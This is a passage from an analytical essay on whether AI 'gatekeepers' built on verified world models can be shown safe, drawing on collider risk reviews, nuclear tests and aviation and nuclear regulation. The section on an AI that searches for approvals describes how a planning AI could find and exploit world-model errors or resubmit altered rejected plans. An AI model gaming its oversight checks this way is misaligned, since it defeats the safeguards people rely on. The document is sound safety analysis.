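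They also found that assessors who try to use a log conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions if it shows that the monitor failed but not whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. A gatekeeper's log would need to record false approvals separately from needless refusals, because only false approvals can directly cause a catastrophe.

### An AI that searches for approvals

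So far the trials have been a fair sample of the actions the gatekeeper will face. An AI that searches for useful plans does not produce a fair sample. Suppose the world model wrongly approves one plan in a million, and the AI runs a million plans through it before choosing one. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of those plans is a false approval is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

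Whether the AI acts on a false approval it finds depends on how it chooses among the approved plans. It will normally choose the plan with the greatest predicted benefit, and false approvals may do unusually well on that measure. The chance of choosing a bad plan could therefore be higher than the roughly one in a million that random choice would give. For example, a plan that overloads the voltage controls might carry more power than any plan that respects their limits. A world model that leaves out those limits would then rate the dangerous plan as both safe and better than the alternatives.

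If wrongly approved plans always looked better than sound ones, the AI would choose a wrongly approved plan 63% of the time. In practice the risk should lie between one in a million and 63%, depending on how closely the model's errors are related to how useful a plan looks. Testing the model on randomly chosen plans would not narrow this range. In the worst case, keeping the error rate for chosen plans at one in a trillion would require an error rate of 10⁻¹⁸ among the plans searched.

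Designers should test the world model on plans that the AI itself proposes, which is much better than testing it on other plans. But the results apply only to that AI and the amount of searching it did during the test. A more capable successor might find errors that its predecessor missed, even if the world model hasn't changed.

The AI could also change a rejected plan slightly and resubmit it, so the model would have to be right about every variant. A test that tried only one form of each dangerous plan could miss variants that the model would wrongly approve.

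### What each kind of world model could offer

The available evidence depends on how people build the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish six levels, numbered 0 to 5 by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The table's last two columns, an assessment of what could support each level, are not part of their scheme.

| Level | World model | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
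|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the AI's training | Trials of the AI itself | Anything unlike the trials |
| 1 | Black-box simulator learned from data | Accurate predictions on new data | Untried actions and new conditions |
| 2 | Learned distribution over models of cause and effect | Whether it gives enough weight to established scientific models | Whether any of its models is right |
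| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The audit, and experiments on each mechanism | Errors the experts miss |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The proof, and the record of physics | Whether the real equipment matches its description |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | The proof alone | Harm that depends on how the world responds |

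At the two lowest levels, nearly all the evidence is statistical, so the rule of three applies in full. A black-box simulator can make wrong predictions with high confidence in a new situation, and testers cannot inspect it to see which assumptions no longer hold. Zou notes that current learned world models usually leave operating assumptions and safety limits outside the model. Someone would therefore have to work out separately when the simulator was no longer reliable.

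At level 2, experts can check how much weight the learned distribution gives their own models. If it gives almost none to the accepted model of a generator, something has probably gone wrong. Passing this check is reassuring, but the accepted model may itself be inaccurate for that generator.

Audits at level 3 can find mistakes that no trial would reveal, such as a missing connection between temperature and line capacity. One way to measure how good the auditors are is to hide errors in a world model and count how many they find. If they find all 300 of 300 hidden errors, then by the rule of three they probably miss fewer than 1% of errors of that kind. This is an excellent result for an audit, but it is far from one in a trillion, and the errors that matter most may be ones that nobody would think to hide.

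A sound abstraction, at level 4, is a model that leaves out detail but includes every outcome the underlying laws allow. It may include dangers that could never occur, but it can't omit a real one as long as its description of the equipment is correct. Dalrymple and colleagues propose something similar for people. The model can allow a whole set of behaviours, and the proof must cover all of them, which bounds the outcome without predicting what a person will do.

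Level 5 has no world model, so it avoids the problem of a false one. A proof could show, for instance, that a controller never commands more than 500 megawatts, whatever happens outside, but not that 500 megawatts is safe, because that depends on the grid. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, without a world model, a verifier can check only how an AI's outputs relate to its inputs.

They also expect designers to mix levels, using stronger models for machinery and weaker ones for society. This is sensible, but a conclusion proved from both is no more certain than the weaker model.

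### Physics and explicit uncertainty

Levels 4 and 5 suggest a serious reply to the statistical argument. We can trust the conservation of energy without running three trillion trials on one particular grid, because evidence from the whole of physics supports it. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best current theories are completely accurate within certain domains, and that a specification can require the AI to keep the system inside those domains. In conservative inference, evidence from physics could justify a very strong prior belief.

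This reply works well for the laws of physics, but most of what can go wrong in a model of a grid is more mundane. No law of physics determines whether a technician changed a voltage regulator's settings last month, or whether a protection relay will trip at the voltage listed in its manual. The Bonneville Power Administration found that most of its power-plant models were inaccurate, though the laws of electromagnetism were not at fault. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that deriving models from basic physics would be immensely complex computationally.

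Another reply is that a world model can include uncertainty about itself. Suppose the designers think there is a 1% chance that they have misdescribed the voltage controls. They can include both descriptions and have the verifier either approve only actions that are safe under both or report a weaker guarantee. A guarantee that weakens when knowledge is poor is much better than one that doesn't. This approach would also make the gatekeeper refuse many unusual actions, which are the ones that most need caution.

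However, this handles only the alternatives that a person or learning method has included. The expert panel on the Iberian blackout called it the first event of its kind, and a set of models built beforehand might not have included it. The designers would have to estimate the probability that none of their models matches reality. If the limit on catastrophe is one in a million per year, the chance that such a gap leads to one within a year would also have to be below one in a million. The models cannot supply that number, and the record of careful safety arguments that turned out to be wrong is also relevant to estimating it. More computing power would bring approximate calculations closer to the correct probabilities for the existing models and data, but it would not add new observations.

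### Does AI capability show that accurate models are possible?

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if AI can become powerful enough to be a serious danger, it must also be possible to build sufficiently accurate world models. They reason that many of the worst scenarios involve an AI that makes complicated plans and carries them out very reliably, which requires it to predict the world well.

An AI can be dangerous with much less accuracy than a gatekeeper needs to be safe. An AI whose plans to seize control worked nine times in ten would be terrifying, but a gatekeeper that was right that often would be useless. Even so, it is hard to argue both that the world is too chaotic to model and that an AI could reliably take it over.

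A planning AI can choose to work in the parts of the world it understands best, watch what happens and correct its mistakes. It does not need to know what would have happened under the plans it rejected. But a gatekeeper that alone decides whether an AI may act has to be right about every plan it approves before anyone acts on it, including plans an AI has found by searching through millions.

Even if some future AI contains a sufficiently accurate world model, people would still need a reason to believe that the model is accurate. If the AI had carried out a thousand complicated plans without a failure, the rule of three would show only that its failure rate on similar plans was probably below 0.3%. People could ask the AI how accurate its model is, but they would then be trusting the AI, which the gatekeeper was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument from capability therefore gives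 some reason to think that an accurate world model can exist, but almost none to think that anyone could demonstrate its accuracy.

Littlewood and Strigini drew the same distinction for ordinary software in 1993. They thought engineers might build an ultra-reliable system but not know it was that reliable until it had been in use for a very long time.

A capable AI could still help by searching the world model for mistakes, designing experiments to expose them, and comparing the model's predictions with far more measurements than human engineers have time to check. If people could confirm each mistake themselves, they would not have to trust the AI that found it. This might improve the model a great deal. But when the AI stops finding mistakes, people must judge whether none are left or it has missed some, and the same statistical limits apply as when a test finds no errors.

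## The chance that the safety argument itself is wrong

If testing cannot show that the error rate is low enough, people could try to show it by argument. Physicists have done this for experiments that could in theory have destroyed the Earth, and some concluded that the risk was far below one in a million. But such a figure is reliable only if the argument behind it is sound.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how much this matters. Let *X* be the disaster and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A safety report estimates P(X | A), the probability of disaster if its own argument is sound. What people need to know is P(X), which also includes the case where the argument is flawed:

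P(X) = P(X | A) · P(A) + P(X | not A) · P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Its readers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk is about a thousand times what the report calculated, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Even if the report had found the disaster to be impossible, the total risk would still be one in a million.

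This correction matters only when the calculated risk is very small. Adding one in a million to a risk of 10% barely changes it. But if an argument puts the risk at one in a billion, doubts about the argument are more likely to raise that estimate than lower it because, as Ord and colleagues point out, almost any other probability is higher.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

To estimate how common flaws are, Ord and colleagues start with retracted scientific papers. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about six papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

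This is a rough guide at best. Many flawed papers never get retracted, which suggests that the true rate is higher. But some retractions are due to fraud, and physicists writing a safety report for a collider may be more careful than the average biomedical researcher. Even with a flaw rate of one in 10,000, the risk in the example would be about a hundred times what the report calculated.

Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, each of which can fail:

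P(A) = P(theory adequate) · P(model adequate, given the theory) · P(calculations correct)

"Adequate" means accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for the path of an asteroid but not for the electrons in an atom. In the 19th century, Lord Kelvin calculated the Earth's age from its loss of heat and got between 20 and 40 million years. His theory was inadequate because nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside. A physicist who left radioactivity out of the calculation today would have an adequate theory but an inadequate model.

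Calculation errors are common even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital studies suggest that staff get about 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts make fewer mistakes, but they still consider one per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

A gatekeeper's proof checker would remove most errors of this last kind, but perhaps not all of them. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another read them as metric. If a sensor on the grid reported in different units from those used in the world model, every step of the proof could be valid and the approval still wrong.

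### Igniting the atmosphere

Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen. If a bomb made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding air until its nitrogen fused too. The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller analysed this possibility in a report that Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946, after the first explosions.

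The physicists compared the rate at which fusion adds energy to the hot air with the rate at which fast-moving electrons lose energy as radiation, most of which escapes because air is transparent to it. If the losses exceed the gains at every temperature, the reaction dies out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed that the nuclei react about as often as their size allows. The losses were still greater than the gains.

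In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), the physicist Adrian Kent finds the analysis by Konopinski and his colleagues convincing but notes their reservations. They mentioned a "distant probability" that the reaction could spread in a more complicated way than they had assumed, and they wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

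The model's influence on the decision to hold the first nuclear test was close to total. Physicists had checked parts of the theory in laboratories, but nobody had seen what a nuclear explosion does to air, and no other evidence was likely to reveal a mistake in time. If the air had ignited, nothing could have stopped the reaction. The model was right, but this may be the closest that any real decision has come to the highest-risk cell.

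It was also an unusually favourable case. The physicists had one question to answer, and the worst assumption about nitrogen was easy to identify. Because the answer was reassuring even under that assumption, they did not need to know the true reaction rate. A world model of a power grid has thousands of uncertain inputs, and it is often unclear whether a higher or lower value is more dangerous. A higher voltage, for example, might make one action safer and another more dangerous.

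The physicists had a good argument but no probability to go with it. The well-known story about Arthur Compton's limit on the risk comes from an interview published in 1959. The interview gave the limit as three in a million, a tenth of the figure in the version told earlier. Kent found nothing in the analysis that anyone could have used to calculate such a number. He asked Hans Bethe, a leading physicist at Los Alamos, who replied through an intermediary that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If the argument was sound, the risk was essentially zero, so any remaining risk came from the chance of a flaw, which nobody seems to have estimated.

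### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a thermonuclear bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb produced 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

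Ord and colleagues use this as their main example of a failed model. They repeat the usual explanation that the designers ignored the reactions of lithium-7, one of the fuel's ingredients, and that these reactions supplied most of the energy.

In *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, Bates and Chadwick (2024) say that explanation is false. Modern simulations at Los Alamos, where both work, show that lithium-7 did not contribute very significantly to the yield. A colleague at Livermore, the other main American weapons laboratory, got similar results using that laboratory's own codes. Bates and Chadwick suggest that the designers may have misjudged how the bomb's materials behave under extreme conditions, but think the real reason may never be fully understood.

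The paper therefore contains an undetected error of the kind it discusses. The error barely weakens the paper's argument, since the yield was still more than twice the prediction, but nobody can now say with confidence whether the theory, the model or the calculations were to blame.

The mistaken explanation lasted so long because it was plausible. The designers had treated lithium-7 crudely, and between March and July 1954 the estimated rate of the key reaction rose more than sixfold. Scientists had found a real error in the right part of the model, but a different error had caused the surprise. After an accident with a gatekeeper, engineers might likewise correct a mistake in the world model and return the system to service without fixing the mistake that caused the accident.

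The predicted yield depended heavily on calculations. Earlier tests provided some evidence, but they were of limited use because this bomb used a new kind of fuel. The error had serious consequences, though nowhere near global ones, and the explosion itself showed that the prediction was wrong and gave later designers a measured yield to use.

### Strange matter at Brookhaven

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. Some people feared that the collider could create a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing many "strange" quarks. They feared that the strangelet might convert ordinary nuclei into more strange matter until it consumed the Earth.

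Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Jaffe and Busza, to review the danger. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* identifies four conditions for a disaster. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm. The collider would also have to be able to make these lumps, and they would have to be negatively charged, because ordinary nuclei repel positive ones. Each condition seemed unlikely on theoretical grounds.

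Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, also provided evidence, because some of them are heavy nuclei. Jaffe and colleagues calculate that the Moon has survived about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on its surface at energies that earlier accelerators had reached.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, found a gap in this reasoning. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would move fast and probably break up before it came to rest. RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly and survive. Dar and colleagues therefore considered collisions between two cosmic rays in space, some of which are also nearly head-on. The resulting strangelets would end up in new stars and destroy them in supernova-like explosions. Supernovae are rare, so the chance of disaster at RHIC had to be below about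 two in a billion per year.

This argument also has a gap. Jaffe and colleagues explain that a strangelet that lived only slightly longer than a ten-millionth of a second would decay in space long before it reached a star, but might survive long enough at RHIC to cause a catastrophe. Kent described further ways around the bounds in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), but noted that these left the theoretical arguments untouched. Jaffe and colleagues say that they ultimately rely on those theoretical arguments.

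Models had a high but not total influence on the judgment that RHIC was safe. The Moon's survival and the supernova rate are real evidence, and they could have revealed some kinds of danger. But to apply this evidence to RHIC, physicists needed assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has ever observed.

### Kent's criticism of the bounds

In a 2003 paper, Kent accepts the physics for the sake of argument and asks whether the bounds on the risk of catastrophe are low enough. He multiplies each bound by the six billion people then alive to get the expected deaths it allows. Dar and colleagues' main bound, two in a hundred million over ten years, allows up to 120. The most cautious bound in the Brookhaven review, about one in 100,000, allows up to 60,000. Kent thinks nobody would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

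He emphasises that these are upper limits, not estimates, so the true risk could be zero. But the physicists had presented the limits as reassuring in themselves. In the first version of their review, Jaffe and colleagues wrote that a bound of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They removed such remarks after Kent criticised them.

Dar and colleagues said that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. If the yearly risk were at their limit of two in a billion, the chance of destroying the Earth in that time would be

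1 − (1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹)^500,000,000 ≈ 63%

Kent suggests how the Brookhaven reviewers might have gone wrong. The Moon's survival is very strong evidence against a high risk of disaster at RHIC, because if the risk were high, the Moon would almost certainly have been destroyed by now. But it is much weaker evidence against a small risk. Under the most cautious assumptions in the first version of the review, the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving until now even if RHIC had a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. Likewise, a test without failures is much stronger evidence against a high failure rate than against a low one.

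Ord and colleagues add that Dar and colleagues' argument has about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of a calculation or modelling mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly risk that the argument was supposed to establish.

Five years after the collider started running, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a more basic flaw in the safety argument. If particle collisions often destroyed planets, only people on surviving planets could look at the evidence, so the Earth's survival so far is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using estimates of when planets formed, and still found that the risk from accelerators was below one in a trillion per year, which supported the original conclusion.

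### Black holes at CERN

A different fear was that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create a microscopic black hole that would swallow the Earth. The main argument that this could not happen has changed twice.

Around 1999, physicists argued that colliders could not make black holes. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts how advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind that argument. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that CERN's 2003 safety report relied instead on Hawking radiation, through which quantum theory predicts that black holes lose energy. A tiny black hole should therefore vanish almost instantly. But nobody had directly observed Hawking radiation, and some physicists suggested using the LHC to test whether it exists.

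Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore asked what would happen if black holes did not evaporate. Their case has three layers:

1. Basic quantum principles, and several separate derivations of Hawking radiation, imply that microscopic black holes decay.
2. If they do not decay, they probably keep the electric charge that most of them would be created with. The Earth and the Sun would then have stopped the charged black holes that cosmic rays produced, and both are still here.
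3. If black holes are stable and also neutral, they either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see.

The third layer depends on the size of the extra dimensions of space in these theories. If gravity returns to its ordinary form at a distance below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would take longer than the Sun's natural lifetime to seriously harm the Earth. If the distance is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes from cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs, which are dense enough to stop them, in much less time than those stars have existed. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest possible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star.

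This is an impressive argument, and Ord and colleagues praise its structure. *The Black Hole Case* observes that it depends on eight particular white dwarfs. CERN's reviewers, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), made a stronger claim than the paper they relied on when they wrote in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that black holes from the LHC "present no conceivable danger".

Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference, and correctly objects that the chance that the estimate is wrong is much higher than that. Almost all the risk comes from the chance of a flaw, so it makes no practical difference whether the figure is 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

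The safety conclusion survived when two of the reasons for it became doubtful. It seems fairer to find this reassuring than to suspect that the conclusion came first and the arguments were chosen to fit it, since each new argument dealt with a possibility that the previous one had dismissed. But the history also shows that leading physicists can treat an assumption as secure and have reason to doubt it within a few years.

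### Independent arguments and harmless flaws

The best reply to Ord and colleagues' concern that a safety argument may be flawed is the one they recommend, which is to use several independent arguments. If three independent arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, the chance that all three are flawed is one in a billion. But a shared false assumption would make them fail together far more often, as can happen with two models trained on the same data. Kent warns that the theoretical and empirical arguments about strangelets are not independent, because a surprise in the theory could also undermine the calculations about the Moon.

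The black hole argument has an advantage over two proofs based on the same world model, because if its first layer fails, its second is more likely to hold. A black hole would lose its charge through a process closely related to Hawking radiation. If Hawking radiation did not exist, the black hole would probably stay charged, and the second layer would apply.

Another reply is that most flaws are harmless. Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive and a one-in-10,000 chance of a flaw in the safety argument, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They think it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

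A figure well below 0.15% still seems defensible for colliders, although nobody can calculate it. Even if a paper about strangelets contains a mistake, all four conditions for a disaster would have to be true. Jaffe and colleagues note that the assumptions that invalidate the empirical bounds would not make dangerous strangelets more likely. The flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found also turned out to be harmless.

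The same reply is much weaker for a gatekeeper. An AI that searches for actions the gatekeeper will approve may find the mistakes in the gatekeeper's world model, whereas nothing in a particle collider searches for mistakes in the collider's safety report. So a flaw in the world model is more likely to cause harm than a flaw in a paper about black holes.

### Does the reasoning forbid everything?

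No safety argument is certain, and a tiny chance of a flaw can matter when the stakes are high enough, but this doesn't mean that nobody should ever do anything new. Ord and colleagues consider the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that dropping it won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible way in which it could, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out.

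This works for pencils, but a new collider or an untried switching plan is different because people can describe how it might cause a disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) discusses the related worry that anyone could block an activity by claiming that it has a tiny chance of enormous harm. It replies that this worry doesn't apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny. That is a good answer for AI as a whole, but it doesn't settle whether a gatekeeper should approve a particular action whose calculated risk is one in a trillion.

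Kent is less worried that strict standards would stop all progress. He thinks that more theoretical work, perhaps with cautious preliminary experiments, could have greatly reduced the bounds for RHIC before it ran at full power, though this would have caused some delay. When an action is merely profitable, refusing it costs only the profit. But a gatekeeper responding to an oscillation on the grid cannot wait, and refusing to act may also cause a blackout. Its designers would have to compare the chance of a flaw in the case for acting with the chance of a flaw in the case for leaving the grid to the backup controller.

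Ord and colleagues also apply their reasoning to themselves. Suppose there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that people should take safety reports at face value. In the first example, the risk would then be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

This is still a hundred times what the report calculated.

### From one question to a million actions

RHIC's designers expected about 200 billion gold collisions in ten years. The collisions were all of the same kind, so one safety argument covered them, and physicists could spend years looking for flaws in it. Giddings and Mangano needed nearly 90 pages to analyze the risk from black holes alone. But a gatekeeper that handles a million actions a year has an average of 32 seconds to assess each one.

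Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI can answer that every approval uses the same world model, so experts can study the model for years before anyone uses it. How much this helps depends on how flaws are distributed. Suppose people will tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per year, and arguments have a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw.

If the only possible flaw is a shared one, such as a wrong description of how generators control voltage, the yearly risk is one in a thousand multiplied by the chance that this flaw causes a catastrophe during the year. That chance must then be no more than one in a thousand, which would be hard to defend when the AI has a million opportunities a year to run into the flaw.

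If each action instead depends on its own assumptions, such as the state of a particular line that day, about 1,000 approvals a year will be based on flawed arguments. Each of these could have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. A real gatekeeper would have flaws both in the shared model and in the assumptions specific to each action, and years of studying the shared model would do little about the flaws in those specific assumptions.

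Ord and colleagues suggest several ways to make flaws in a safety argument rarer. Independent analysts can repeat the calculations, and a "red team" can try to show that the danger is real while a "blue team" makes an objective assessment. Analysts can also check whether the argument correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, much as grid engineers compare their models with recorded disturbances. Ord and colleagues think these methods could often reduce the chance of error by several orders of magnitude.

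Reducing the chance of a serious shared flaw to one in a million would bring the world model within the limit for shared flaws, even if every such flaw led to catastrophe. This is the most promising route for anyone who wants to justify a gatekeeper by argument. However, by the rule of three, showing that the rate was that low would require a record of about three million comparable arguments without a serious flaw. There have been only a handful of reviews like those for RHIC and the LHC, and at least one of them contained an important mistake.

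New kinds of action also require new arguments. When physicists proposed a collider with about seven times the energy of the LHC, Sokolov and Pshirkov had to redo the analysis, including how often the Earth would trap a black hole (*Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, 2016). A gatekeeper's auditors might have to do the same many times a day.

The collider reviewers also had evidence from natural collisions. Ellis and colleagues estimate that cosmic-ray collisions in the visible universe have been equivalent to 10³¹ complete LHC programmes. There is no such natural evidence for a new switching plan for the Spanish grid. When an AI proposes an action that nobody has taken before, the world model may have as much influence on the decision as the calculation about burning the atmosphere had, but the model's designers may have no single worst-case assumption that would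 settle whether the action is safe.

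## How safety regulators treat a single safeguard against catastrophe

Unlike the physicists who worried about igniting the atmosphere, aircraft makers, reactor operators and medical device companies have to satisfy outside regulators. Those regulators have often had to decide whether one component or one model may be all that prevents a disaster. Aviation regulators mostly forbid this. Britain's nuclear regulator limits the reliability that anyone may claim for a single computer system, and the FDA decides case by case. The United States still keeps nuclear weapons but stopped explosive tests of them decades ago, so it has to rely on models to some extent.

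### Why aviation has a separate rule for single failures

Under 14 CFR 25.1309, a regulation of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), manufacturers must design the systems of a large aircraft so that any catastrophic failure is extremely improbable and does not result from a single failure. The Federal Register (2024) published the rule that set the current wording in August 2024. Europe's specification for large aeroplanes, CS-25, contains the same requirements.

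The FAA's compliance guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines a catastrophic failure as one that would kill at least two people, usually with the loss of the plane. It defines "extremely improbable" as an average of about one in a billion per flight-hour, or less. Regulators derived that figure from accident records. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight-hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. If a plane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures, each can happen at most about once in a billion flight-hours without raising that rate.

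The FAA tells engineers to assume that any single part will fail during any one flight, "regardless of its probability", and to show that the plane would survive. If a valve's failure would crash the plane, the design breaks this rule even if the manufacturer calculates that the valve will fail only once in ten billion hours, which is ten times better than the probability limit.

The single-failure rule is older than the probability limit. Engineers in the early years of aviation judged systems by whether they could tolerate a single fault. The FAA began assigning probabilities in 1982, by which time planes had many more functions whose loss would be catastrophic. It intended the probabilities to supplement engineering judgement, and it still considers a calculation alone generally insufficient to show that a failure is extremely improbable, because the data and methods are too uncertain.

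Ord and colleagues' reasoning about flawed safety arguments explains why this caution is sensible. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the engineers overlooked a defect that makes the valve fail once in 100,000 hours. That possibility alone adds a risk of one in 100 million per hour, a hundred times the calculated rate and ten times the limit. The single-failure rule protects passengers even if the calculation is wrong, because it requires the plane to be able to fly without the valve.

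The FAA also counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. If the same contaminated fluid could jam two valves, the two jams count as one failure. By this rule, two world models trained on the same data would count as a single safeguard until someone showed that they did not share their errors, which the earlier statistical results suggest would be hard.

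A backup can also fail without anyone noticing, which leaves the plane one failure away from disaster. The FAA wants manufacturers to eliminate such hidden failures where they can, and otherwise to keep the chance that one is present to about one in a thousand or less. If the chance is one in a thousand, the remaining part can fail at most about once in a million hours for the combination to stay within the limit. A monitor added to a gatekeeper could also stop working without its designers noticing until the world model made a mistake.

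### What the aviation rule leaves out

Planes contain single parts whose failure could kill everyone on board. Separate rules cover the wing structure and the spinning discs inside the engines, which can burst through the casing. The FAA also lets manufacturers disregard a failure if any knowledgeable and experienced person would unequivocally say that it will not happen, but manufacturers cannot use probabilities to make that case. Most of these exceptions concern physical parts that engineers understand well and can often inspect for cracks.

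Software is harder to assess. The FAA treats a design mistake as an error that may cause a failure, and does not ask manufacturers to estimate how often such mistakes occur. Because a complex system may be impossible to test exhaustively, the FAA accepts development assurance, a disciplined process for finding mistakes in the requirements, design and finished product. The process becomes more rigorous as the possible harm increases.

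The Boeing 777 gives supporters of gatekeepers a useful precedent. Its main flight computers use three different kinds of processor, but all run programs compiled from the same source code, so a mistake in that code could affect them all. Regulators accepted the design without a measured error rate for the code. However, pilots can switch these computers off and fly through simpler electronics. The computers also do a well-defined job, and their designers did not have to predict how the rest of the world would respond to whatever plan an AI might propose.

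The single-failure rule also depends on recognising which failures are catastrophic. On Boeing's 737 MAX, a false reading from one sensor could cause the flight-control software to push the plane's nose down repeatedly. Boeing rated this failure less than catastrophic because it expected pilots to recognise and correct it within seconds, so relying on one sensor seemed acceptable. The failure contributed to crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

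In its current guidance, the FAA tells manufacturers to verify that crews will recognise a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond in time. The FAA does not consider it feasible to quantify the probability of crew error, so a manufacturer cannot assume that pilots will catch 99% of faults. The designers of a gatekeeper could make a mistake like Boeing's if they used the world model to decide which actions were dangerous enough to need a second safeguard. If the model underestimated an action's harm, it would both approve the action and exempt it from the second safeguard.

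### Britain's limit on what one computer may claim

A reactor's protection system does nothing until something goes wrong, such as a cooling pump stopping, and then shuts the reactor down. Engineers describe its reliability by the probability that it fails when needed, called the probability of failure on demand. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives one in 10,000 as the best figure that an operator can justifiably claim for any single computer-based safety system. The claim limit depends on how important the system is to safety:

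| Class of system | Failure probability ONR will initially accept | Lowest failure probability an operator may claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

These limits apply to claims, so a system may be more reliable than its operator is allowed to say. Without a robust justification, an operator may assume only that a computer system works about seven times in ten.

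To justify a failure probability of one in 10,000, the operator must show that the supplier followed excellent practice at every stage, and a separate team must examine the finished product, preferably by different methods. If that team finds many faults, the operator must correct them and also re-examine how the supplier produced the system, since whatever let those faults through may have let others through too. ONR suggests about 46,000 realistic tests without a failure to demonstrate this probability with 99% confidence, which agrees with the formula for failure-free trials.

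A claim of one in 100,000 would need about 460,000 tests. That might be feasible for some systems, so the amount of testing required is probably not the only reason for the limit. ONR emphasises that computer systems are complex and vulnerable to systematic failure, in which the same mistake recurs whenever the same conditions do. If the engineers who wrote the tests misunderstood what happens in a real accident, running ten times as many tests would not reveal their mistake. ONR accepts that better software engineering could one day justify a stricter figure.

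Operators cannot avoid the limit by combining many weak systems. ONR advises inspectors to accept a combined failure rate no better than about one in ten for all such low-integrity systems in one accident sequence, even though multiplying the rates of three systems that each fail one time in ten would give one in a thousand. Otherwise operators could claim a great deal of safety from weak systems whose failures might be related. The same objection would apply to a developer who added a dozen mediocre monitors to a gatekeeper and multiplied their failure rates.

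If a top-category safety function needs two different systems and one is computer-based, ONR expects the other to work without computers. The best-known example is Sizewell B, a British reactor that began generating in 1995. The designers of its computer-based primary protection system first aimed to claim one failure in 10,000 demands, but after long arguments about the software they settled for one in 1,000. They could accept the weaker claim because the reactor also has a secondary protection system that uses magnetic logic instead of software.

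ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) gives the general reason for this approach. Extra copies of a system help against independent failures, but a design or software error can disable every copy at once, so the possibility of a common-cause failure limits how reliable the whole system can be. The numerical limit appears in the more detailed guide, not in the draft principles on this subject. ONR (2026) consulted on the draft from July to September and planned to publish the final version by the end of the year.

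A human operator would usually not count as the other safeguard against a fast-moving fault. In its draft, ONR asks for automatic protection that needs no human help for about the first 30 minutes. By that standard, an official with 32 seconds to review each of a gatekeeper's approvals would add very little protection, even with independent evidence.

### The US policy on common-cause failure

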